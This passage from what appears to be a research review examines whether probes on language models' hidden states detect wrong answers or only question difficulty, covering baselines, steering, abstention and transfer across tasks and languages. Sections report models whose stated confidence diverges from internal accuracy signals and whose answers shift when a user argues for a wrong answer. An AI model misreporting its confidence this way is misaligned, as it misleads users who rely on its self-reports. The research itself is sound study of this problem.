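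Bulut also ran a preregistered test on two other small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B. A baseline using the problem's official difficulty level, its topic and simple facts about its text had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen summary measures of entropy and movement in the hidden states over the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85. With only 17 test problems, the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result with 256 answers per problem is stronger, but it covers only one model, one subject and the opening of the reasoning.

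### Early signs within a question

Kirin found a within-question signal early in the reasoning. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a small "looped" model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, on deciding whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, while the probabilities of the same tokens reached only 0.515.

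Most of that lead disappeared once the baseline accounted for difficulty. The question's length and the number of steps in the proof scored 0.686 by themselves. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. On these, a baseline of token probabilities plus six facts about the question scored 0.681, the hidden states scored 0.683, and all of them together scored 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline had an interval of −0.006 to 0.109. Across 31 random ways of dividing the questions for cross-validation, the interval excluded zero in 16. The baseline was also stricter than any that could be used in practice, because one of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would have for a new question.

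The test within questions gave a clearer result. It compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain a difference in their scores. On the harder set, the test portion contained 73 such pairs, from 43 questions. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. When every answer in the set was scored by a probe that had not been trained on its question, the right answer scored higher in 71% of all 237 pairs.

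The probe may have detected attempts that were about to end too early. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. It read tokens from before the conclusion, so it wasn't simply checking a finished answer. Bulut's two problems with unusually short wrong answers seem to show the same effect.

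The signal was also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on words and word fragments in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned for the task, ranked 72% correctly. The probe beat DeBERTa within questions on an earlier set, in a comparison that Kirin treats as descriptive, but it did not beat DeBERTa on the held-out pairs.

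The result has not been replicated elsewhere so far, though the other tests were too small to rule it out. On grade-school maths, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval of 45% to 61%. The model got about 95% of those problems right, so few had both a right and a wrong answer to compare. On a sister model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval of 46% to 67%.

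### A stronger signal in finished answers

Comparisons between answers to the same question give better results for probes that read a complete answer. On trivia questions with both right and wrong answers, Xi and colleagues' probe ranked the right answers above the wrong ones much more often than chance, but less reliably than it did across answers pooled from all questions. Agreement among sampled answers worked about as well.

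*A Heckler in the Hidden State* tested six diffusion language models, including DiffuCoder. The probe was the difference between the average hidden states of passing and failing programs, and every comparison was between attempts at the same problem. Across the six models, the best layer's within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they reported.

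Comparing attempts at the same problem removes differences in difficulty, but failing programs might still look different, such as by being longer or messier. The experimenters therefore made small edits to working code, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and tested whether the probe could distinguish edited versions that still passed the tests from ones that failed. For DiffuCoder, the probe's AUROC was 0.670 on 392 edited programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another. Differences in style can hardly explain these scores. However, hidden states had no clear advantage over the model's own output. On DiffuCoder's own attempts at only 19 problems, the probe scored 0.842 and the entropy of the output tokens scored 0.838.

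*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports pooled and within-problem AUROCs for programs that two conventional models wrote and then judged. When the training and test programs were in the same programming language, methods trained on gpt-oss-20b's hidden states had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86 pooled and 0.69 to 0.78 within problems. When the language changed, the AUROCs for both models were 0.67 to 0.81 pooled and only 0.58 to 0.64 within problems. For Qwen3-Coder, P(True), which needs no training, had the best within-problem AUROC after the change.

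Together, these results suggest that information about the question is available from the start, while information about the particular answer builds up as the model writes it. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in token certainty. Average certainty over the opening of a response ranked questions by difficulty almost as well as average certainty over the full response, but it was near chance at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. Certainty distinguished these answers best near the end of the response, though still only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.633 over the final answer's tokens alone.

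The results of Orgad and colleagues at different token positions fit the same account. Their probe at the end of the question uses only the question, and moving it to the last token of the exact answer raised the AUROC by up to 0.23. A gain that large is hard to attribute to question difficulty alone. The later hidden state could still contain a better estimate of difficulty, and only a test that compares right and wrong answers to the same question would rule that out. Kale's probes also scored higher after the answer than before it. The null result for the first few tokens therefore may not hold for probes that read the answer itself.

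### Baselines that use no hidden states

Within-question tests need several answers to each question, but many datasets have only one. The alternative is to compare the probe with simpler predictors, though the result can depend on the choice of predictors.

Di Cicco found that prompt length predicted correctness much less well than the probe did, and more flexible models given only prompt length did no better. Di Cicco then used linear regression to predict each value in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and retrained the probe on the remainder. The AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so length explains little of the probe's success. However, the tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and the baseline did not include the tier. A probe that had learned to recognise hard tasks from their content would still have scored well after length was removed.

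*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used stricter baselines on 784 factual questions, some of them about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 47% of the older questions correctly and 20% of the newer ones. Text features such as the year mentioned distinguished newer questions from older ones with at least 94% accuracy, so a "correctness" probe could do well by recognising recent topics. The simplest of the four baselines used the words of the question, and the fullest also used the topic and the question-writer's category of expected difficulty. Qwen's hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline, which is within the variation between cross-validation folds. They improved the prediction of whether a failure would be a refusal or a wrong answer by 7.4 points.

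The margin depended on the model. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9 points over the text baselines, while those of Qwen3-1.7B added 4.4. The larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8, so size was not the reason. About 83% of Llama's margin remained when the evaluation left out refusals. All of these probes read the last prompt token, before the model had answered. Llama's margin therefore shows that its hidden states are much better than the wording at predicting which questions it will fail, but not that a probe can recognise a wrong answer. Some of that advantage may not be specific to the model, since probes in *Masked by Consensus* often did as well on another model's hidden states.

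A baseline can also use the model's written reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, including the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. When predicting whether the final answer to a hard maths problem was right, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.81 for the probe on both models. The difference was statistically significant, but smaller than the 0.05 that the experimenters had set in advance as evidence that a probe uses information from the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction.

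The same study tried to find the step at which a wrong solution went irretrievably wrong. To label that step, the experimenters restarted the model from various points in its reasoning, usually 8 or 16 times at each, and looked for the point after which almost no attempt recovered. They then compared probes with a rule that looks only at length. For a solution with $L$ steps, the rule predicts

$$t = \text{round}\bigl(f \times (L - 1)\bigr)$$

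where $f$ is a single fraction fitted on other problems. If $f$ were 0.7, the rule would pick step 14 of every 21-step solution. It works because the fatal step usually comes late, with a median position 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

A prediction counted as correct if it fell within two steps of the label. On 2,289 wrong solutions by the smaller model, a probe trained to find the fatal step did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five such probes beat the rule under one of two training set-ups, which suggests that the hidden states hold some information beyond length. On the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule in all five runs. A better probe might still succeed, because the labels are noisy, resting on so few restarts, and for about half of the solutions the hidden state stored for the final step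 came from an earlier step. But without the length rule as a comparison, a probe that had only learned to guess a late step would have seemed able to find errors.

### Matching the control to the claim

No single control suits every study, because researchers make different claims about probes.

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts which questions the model will fail | A classifier on the question's words, length, topic and any difficulty rating |
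| The probe recognises wrong answers | AUROC within questions, from several answers to each |
| The same, with one answer per question | The gain over a strong question-only baseline |
| The hidden states contain more than the visible text | A text classifier or fine-tuned model given the same tokens |
| The probe finds the step where an error occurs | A rule based on position and length |

A probe can beat a question-only baseline that uses just prompt length by estimating difficulty better. Bulut notes that a probe on the hidden states before generation would have been a stronger baseline than text features. Kirin also tested this kind of baseline, adding the hidden state at the last prompt token to the six facts about the question. The first 48 tokens of reasoning still contributed 0.049, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.089. Researchers who already store hidden states can run this check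 with almost no extra computation.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is a more decisive test, but it uses only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. The number of those questions matters more than the number of answers. A model that is right 95% of the time may leave too few, as it did for Kirin on grade-school maths, so experimenters need harder questions or more samples. The result also depends on how the comparisons are averaged. Counting every pair equally gives most weight to questions with a balanced mix of outcomes, while Bulut's main figure weighted each problem by its number of wrong answers. For the four-token probe, the two methods gave 0.515 and 0.496. That difference was harmless, but the choice of method could matter when a few questions provide most of the signal.

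### When difficulty is what a system needs

A difficulty predictor can still be useful. In the two-question example, a system that answered only the easy question would be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% if it answered both, even though it couldn't recognise a single wrong answer. A difficulty score is also enough to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model. Campos and colleagues similarly conclude that their predictors are better suited to deciding which programming problems need further checking than to choosing between programs.

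Difficulty can also guide how many answers to sample. Zhou and colleagues kept sampling answers to each question until 32 had passed a certainty threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, up to a limit of 256 samples. Compared with always drawing 256, this cut generated tokens by 82% and lowered majority-vote accuracy only from 78.7% to 78.4%. Harder questions received more samples on average for all five models. The saving alone wouldn't prove that the certainty score chose the right questions to sample more, since drawing fewer answers to every question would also save tokens.

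A score that reflects only a question's difficulty cannot help choose among several answers to that question, because it is the same for all of them. If one of ten answers to a hard question is correct, picking by this score gives the correct answer 10% of the time, by chance, whereas picking by a score that ranks answers perfectly within each question gives it every time. Either score could have an AUROC of 0.90 when answers to different questions are pooled.

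## Does a probe read something only the model has, and does the model act on it?

If a probe mostly detects how hard a question is, another model reading the same question may predict the failures just as well, without the first model's hidden states. A probe that detected information only the first model has would be more useful. Even then, the model might not use that information when it writes an answer or decides whether to give one.

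### Could another model predict the mistakes as well?

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU exam questions. When the models saw only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 69.0%. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 72% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answers 66%.

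The question-only comparison could hardly have shown a difference between the two predictors, because both were only about three points more accurate than always predicting that Llama would be right, which would have been correct about 66% of the time.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that an outside model can predict whether another model's answers are correct. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models and called the result a generalized correctness model. On MMLU, its AUROC was 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 0.865 for Gemma 3 27B's. Predictors trained only on the answers of the model being judged reached 0.857 and 0.811. The generalized model also beat Llama 3 70B's own confidence in its answers by 0.265. Telling the predictor which model wrote an answer made no meaningful difference, but the wording of the answer helped a lot.

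These results show that an outside predictor with the answer text and a large record of past mistakes can predict correctness better than a model's own confidence does. The comparison did not include a probe on the answering model's frozen hidden states, so it leaves open whether those states add anything. The 2026 conference version of *Generalized Correctness Models* also limits the claim about self-prediction to "several settings we test".

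*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) introduces the Approximate Question-side Effect, which measures how much of a false-answer predictor's success comes from the question alone. The model's own contribution was much smaller than earlier work had reported once this effect was controlled for.

### What agreement between models can hide

*Masked by Consensus* directly tests whether a model's own hidden states predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's do. The researchers gave the same questions to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and saved each model's hidden state at the last token of the question. For example, to predict whether Llama's answers were correct, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on Gemma's and Qwen's.

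On the full test sets, only Gemma's states predicted the model's own correctness reliably better than outside predictors did. But Gemma's states were also the best outside predictor of the other two models' correctness in most factual tests, so they may just represent questions better.

The experimenters suspected that a model's private information was hard to detect because the models agreed so often. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Someone who knew only which factual questions Gemma gets right could therefore predict whether Llama gets them right with about 80% accuracy. In the same way, a probe on Gemma's states can predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's.

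The experimenters removed this shortcut by testing only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on those questions. A retrained probe could have learned to predict the peer's success and reverse the prediction, because the two models' labels there are exact opposites. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on a model's own states minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. This test also includes a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

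| Model whose answers are predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

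When the test covered only disagreements, every model's own states did better on both sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and HotpotQA), but not on maths problems. *Masked by Consensus* reports a factual advantage of about 5%, measured as the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. For example, an increase from 0.50 to 0.534 closes 6.8% of that distance.

The reported differences and percentages imply that probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.80 on all the TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions, but only about 0.5 to 0.57 on the disagreements. Disagreements tend to be borderline questions, which are hard to predict. But the drop also suggests that most of what the probes had learned was difficulty that affects both models equally, which can't help on disagreements.

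The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's states contain private information about Gemma's success, a probe trained on them to predict Llama's success will use it, because it helps on the 80% of questions where the two models agree. On the questions where they disagree, the same information makes the probe's predictions worse. A gap could therefore appear even if only Gemma had private information. But the gap appeared on factual questions for every pair of the three original models. If only one of them had private information, the other two would have shown no gap when paired with each other. This is good evidence that private information exists, but the measured gap probably overstates how much any one model has.

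On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own states was near zero in the early layers, became reliable between about 25% and 40% of the way through the network, and then grew. This pattern is consistent with these layers retrieving facts from memory. In another test, probes on TriviaQA and HotpotQA kept about three quarters of their above-chance performance when each question was replaced with a list of its names and nouns. Much of the signal may therefore be the model's familiarity with the people and things mentioned, which depends partly on its training data.

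All of these probes read the model's hidden states at the end of the question, so they don't show whether those states contain private information once the model starts to answer. In Kirin's tests of early reasoning, a small language model given only the text did about as well as the probe.

### Recall without truth

A model's private information about its own recall may not show whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides wrong answers into two kinds. Some have no basis in what the model learned, such as an invented mayor for a village it has never encountered. Others come from a strong but misleading association. For example, a model might name Almaty as Kazakhstan's capital because the city was the capital until 1997 and many texts mention the two together.

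The hidden states behind errors of association largely overlapped with those behind correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on these errors. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, regardless of whether the answer is true.

This conclusion is compatible with *Masked by Consensus*. A probe could use information specific to one model, such as whether that model is recalling something, and still miss the errors the model recalls most readily. The probe would work best on questions about obscure subjects, where a wrong answer usually means the model had nothing to recall.

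### Why decoding a signal does not show that the model uses it

Like a linear probe, the model's later layers compute weighted sums of the hidden state, but their weights may be quite different from the probe's. For example, one number in the hidden state might reflect how rare the topic is, and another how evenly the model is split between two answers. The model makes more errors on rare topics, so a probe could use the first number to predict errors even if the model's decision to abstain depends only on the second.

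Researchers test for this by *steering*, which means adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a chosen vector to the hidden state while the model runs. If they add the probe's own weight vector, the quantity that drives the decision becomes

$$u^\top (h + \alpha w) = u^\top h + \alpha\, u^\top w$$

If the two vectors are at right angles, $u^\top w = 0$ and steering has no effect, however well the probe predicts errors. The usual measure of alignment is cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Real layers are not linear, so a cosine of 0 doesn't guarantee that steering will fail. Successful steering can also be misleading, because a large push may put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

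### Acting on confidence when abstaining

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the new prompt, they warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

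GPT-4o's calibrated probability for the option it chose in the first run predicted whether it would abstain in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. But the model did not abstain very selectively. It declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

A threshold on the same probability should have done much better. Kumaran and colleagues measured the probability's AUROC as 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If the scores follow normal distributions, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest probability would give an accuracy of about 94%, or about 86% if the AUROC were only 0.80.

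To test for a causal effect, they steered Gemma 3 27B. For correct answers, they measured the gap between the probability of the best option and the probability of abstaining. They then averaged the hidden states of 25 answers with a large gap and subtracted the average for 25 with a small gap. Adding the resulting vector to the model's hidden states lowered the abstention rate from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. The change was small, at most 6% of the hidden state's typical length.

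This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in being correct. The experimenters derived the direction from the probability of abstaining, so it necessarily pointed from abstaining towards answering. They also estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift in probability from the abstain option to the best answer. Because the model chooses the most probable option, that shift is nearly the same as the decision to answer.

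In Gemma, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the option's probability. Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the hidden state held information about correctness, beyond what option probability and stated confidence already reflected, that predicted when the model abstained. This extra information predicted abstention with an AUROC of only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so they found no sign that the model was acting on additional knowledge of its errors.

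### A state closer to commitment than to correctness

The follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separates confidence from the option to abstain. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence, with no mention that it could later abstain. Later, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it or to say "I don't know".

Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. For calibrated token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. The part of stated confidence that token probability could not explain still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (median 0.49).

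The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. Immediately after the answer, one probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness. The weight vectors of the two post-answer probes had a cosine similarity of −0.01.

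The steering vector was the difference between hidden states with high and low stated confidence, minus the part shared with token probability. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The vector was not derived from the probability of abstaining, so the result avoids the circularity of the earlier experiment. It suggests that Gemma's decision to abstain depends on an internal state related to stated confidence, but that state predicts whether Gemma will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

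### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

A model's stated confidence could be a poor guide to its accuracy because the model lacks information about its accuracy, or because it has the information and does not report it. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They fitted one linear probe to predict how often a model answered each question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer.

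On its own, a cosine near zero is weak evidence that the two signals are separate, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Two probes' scores can also be correlated even when their weight vectors are at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore compared groups of ten directions for each signal. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance after they removed the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% after they removed the confidence directions. In a related test, the strongest correlation between combinations of the two signals was 0.40.

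So the signals are mostly separate, though not completely. The cosine also depends on how one defines a direction. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average hidden states instead of probe weights, it reached +0.26. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning, so the request itself must have caused the change.

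They then steered stated confidence. To get a steering vector, they asked the model to rate its confidence on each question under 11 versions of the prompt, and averaged the difference between hidden states with high and low ratings. On maths problems, Mistral 7B's average stated confidence was 64.7% without steering, and the strongest steering lowered it to 23.1% or raised it to 99.0%. At that strength, the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical hidden state, much longer than in the abstention experiments. Some of the prompts had told the model to give low ratings, so the vector may partly reproduce that instruction.

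Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set how strongly they pushed the model's stated confidence on each question. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on maths problems from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the models have the necessary information but fail to express it. The experiment does show that a trained probe could read information about accuracy. But the experimenters linked that information to the stated confidence themselves, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model can do so unaided. Someone who only wants a calibrated estimate could report the probe's output directly.

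### What happens to the signals when the user replies

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four confidence signals through short conversations. Tran trained a probe on a model's first answers, then kept the probe's weights fixed while a user asked again, agreed, or argued for a particular answer. The table shows how well each signal ranked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 195 trivia questions before and after the user argued for a plausible wrong answer.

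| Signal | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe, on held-out questions | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

P(True) worked as well as before, so information about correctness was still available after the reply, but the fixed probe could no longer detect it reliably.

On held-out questions, when the user merely asked again, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.32 for wrong answers that stayed wrong. Tran interprets this to mean that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true. The probe may instead have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the new context, which would also tend to raise the scores of wrong answers, since they start low. The rise also appeared in Llama 3 8B but did not hold up in four other models.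 Tran did not steer the model and makes no causal claim.

Qwen's response to an offer to abstain shows the difference between detecting errors and fixing them. After the user asked again, 81 answers were still wrong and 114 were still right. When Tran then let the model abstain if it was not confident, it did so on 94% of the wrong ones and 62% of the right ones. That leaves about 5 wrong answers and 43 right ones, assuming the right ones did not change. Accuracy on answered questions would rise from 58% to about 90%, but the model would withhold most of its correct answers.

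The model rarely corrected the same errors unless it was given the answer. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn fixed two of the 81 errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. A signal that "Almaty" is probably wrong is enough to withhold it, but doesn't identify "Astana" as the correct answer.

### Pushing along a probe's direction

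Steering towards correctness has the same limit. Researchers typically add one fixed vector to the hidden state for every question, so it can't supply the fact the model lacks for each question. It could still help if many errors had a common cause, such as the model ending its reasoning too early.

Kirin tried to improve the answers of the looped model Ouro-RLTT in this way. Kirin first checked the software by confirming that adding a vector of zero strength left the text unchanged and that stronger vectors had larger effects. The seven methods for choosing the vector's direction included using the probe's weights, taking the difference between average states in successful and unsuccessful answers, and training small networks. All seven changed the model's output, but none consistently made it more accurate on new questions. One network, trained by reinforcement learning, received more reward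 during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks.

The same model's hidden states were more useful for choosing among finished answers. Kirin collected 32 held-out logic questions for which the model had written four usable answers, some right and some wrong. A probe picked a right answer for 27 of them, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. In this case a right answer already existed, so the probe only had to recognise it. (A selector using only surface features such as length picked 24, and the difference from the probe was not statistically clear.)

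Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge because, in these experiments, it helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but changing it did not detectably improve the answers. The evaluations were small enough to miss modest benefits, and Kirin did not test whether the model itself uses the signal.

The failures may have occurred because the model's training never linked these directions to success. Kirin tried to create that link with light fine-tuning, adding a fixed direction during correct answers and subtracting it during wrong ones. After this training, adding the direction on 90 new questions changed the success rate by +0.8 percentage points (interval −3.6 to +5.0). The fine-tuning itself lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

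## Does a probe trained on one task work on another?

Most of the comparisons so far tested a probe on new questions from the same dataset it was trained on. In practice, a probe will also have to handle new subjects, languages and kinds of task. Researchers call any such difference between training data and later data a *distribution shift*.

A shift can damage a probe's ranking, its calibration or both. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average hidden states for correct and wrong answers on the new task, and let $w$ be the weights that the probe learned on the old one. The average gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers is then

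$$w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

If this gap is near zero, the probe can hardly rank the new answers. If it is negative, the probe tends to score incorrect answers above correct ones. Even when the gap stays positive, the hidden states on the new task may all be shifted from the old ones by a common vector $m$. This shift adds $w^\top m$ to every score, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but throws off the calibration and any threshold chosen on the old task.

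Unlike a probe, output probabilities and stated confidence don't rely on weights fitted to one task, but they can still predict correctness better on some tasks than on others.

### How quickly the lead disappears

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) made the training data progressively less like the test data while keeping its amount constant. Their simplest probe was a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, which read middle-layer hidden states averaged over the answer. The table gives its prediction rejection ratio (0 for a random ranking of answers, 1 for a perfect one). Each figure averages results from three test sets, either short-answer questions or tasks with longer outputs, such as news summaries.

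| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Gemma 2 9B, short | Llama, long | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
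| *Sequence probability (no training)* | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the Llama probe scored 0.06 higher than sequence probability when it was trained on the same dataset it was tested on, and lower with any other training data. The Gemma probe never scored higher than sequence probability. Training on one other dataset from the same task worked less well than training on several datasets from a different task, so variety in the training data seems to matter as well as similarity to the test data.

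The size of the drop depends partly on how the answers are graded. The scores in the table come from an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a judging model graded the test answers instead, the Llama probe kept 66% of its original score on short answers in the hardest setting, compared with 51% in the table.

Linear probes still did well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them within each dataset. The hidden states therefore still contain information about correctness, but how they relate to it changes between datasets. Stacey and colleagues also surveyed earlier work and found that 54% of papers tested only one kind of shift and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no labels. That partly explains why published claims about transfer disagree.

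### A new subject

Azaria and Mitchell's original experiment tested its probes on a topic held out from training. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* repeated the experiment with 20 networks per layer and got similar results. For Llama 2 7B at layer 16, accuracy averaged 83%, ranging from 70% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

Most of those statements came from templates, with random substitutions in the false ones, so many of the false statements were absurd. Azaria and Mitchell also had the model OPT-6.7B write its own sentences, and people checked 245 of them. In the repeat study, the last-layer network had an AUROC of 0.77 on these sentences but an accuracy of only 64%. Raising the threshold to about 0.89 increased the accuracy to 73%. Some of the lost accuracy was therefore due to scores that were too high overall, and a few labelled examples were enough to correct this.

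The same study then made the falsehoods harder to spot. For each true statement, the experimenters tried every alternative ending in the dataset and favoured those to which the model assigned high probability. They dropped facts whose true ending did not rank near the top by probability, since the model had probably not learned them. They also built a dataset from the model's own answers to questions. They concluded that the earlier findings held only in part, and that generalising to answers the model had written remained difficult.

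A probe trained on a model's own answers does better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the average hidden state, at the end of the question, for trivia questions that a model would get right, and subtracted the average for those it would get wrong. They then used this one direction on other datasets without retraining. Three covered narrow factual subjects: people's birth years, the countries of cities, and Olympic gold medals. One consisted of simple sums, and another was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They compared the direction with stated confidence and with an "assessor", a classifier trained on the same trivia labels that saw only a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. These are average AUROCs over their six models:

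| Method | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia direction | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Assessor | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The assessor was slightly better on trivia, but its performance fell more when the subject changed. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's own recall that transfers across subjects, beyond what a general description of the question provides. Excluding GSM8K, the trivia direction beat both alternatives in 22 of 24 combinations of model and new dataset.

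On GSM8K, no method was much better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues call this a failure to transfer to mathematical reasoning, and the result on simple sums suggests that the reasoning is more of a difficulty than the numbers. Trivia was also unusually good training data, whereas directions learned from the narrower datasets often transferred poorly and were mostly nearly perpendicular to one another.

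### A new language

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and applied it to five other languages. The probe used a weighted average of all the layers. The questions came from MKQA, which has short factual answers, and from MMLU, whose exam questions were adapted to open-ended answers. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3 8B, using the last token of the answer. In French, the probe scored 0.82 on MKQA and 0.78 on the adapted MMLU.

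| Test | French probe | Probe trained on that language | Mean token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, facts | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Russian, facts | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Japanese, facts | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Spanish, exams | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Russian, exams | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Japanese, exams | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

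The French probe works in other languages, but Kyriakou and colleagues found that it generally ranked answers less well in languages less like French. The pattern wasn't consistent, though, since on the factual questions it scored 0.80 in Russian and only 0.70 in English. It did worst in Japanese, where the automatic grader was also least reliable. But a probe trained on Japanese answers reached 0.87 with the same grader, so grading errors can't explain most of the drop.

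The French probe averaged 0.74 over the six tests, above stated confidence (0.72) but below token probability (0.77), which needed no labels. The probe was much better calibrated than either, but Platt scaling the other two on the same French labels might have removed much of that difference.

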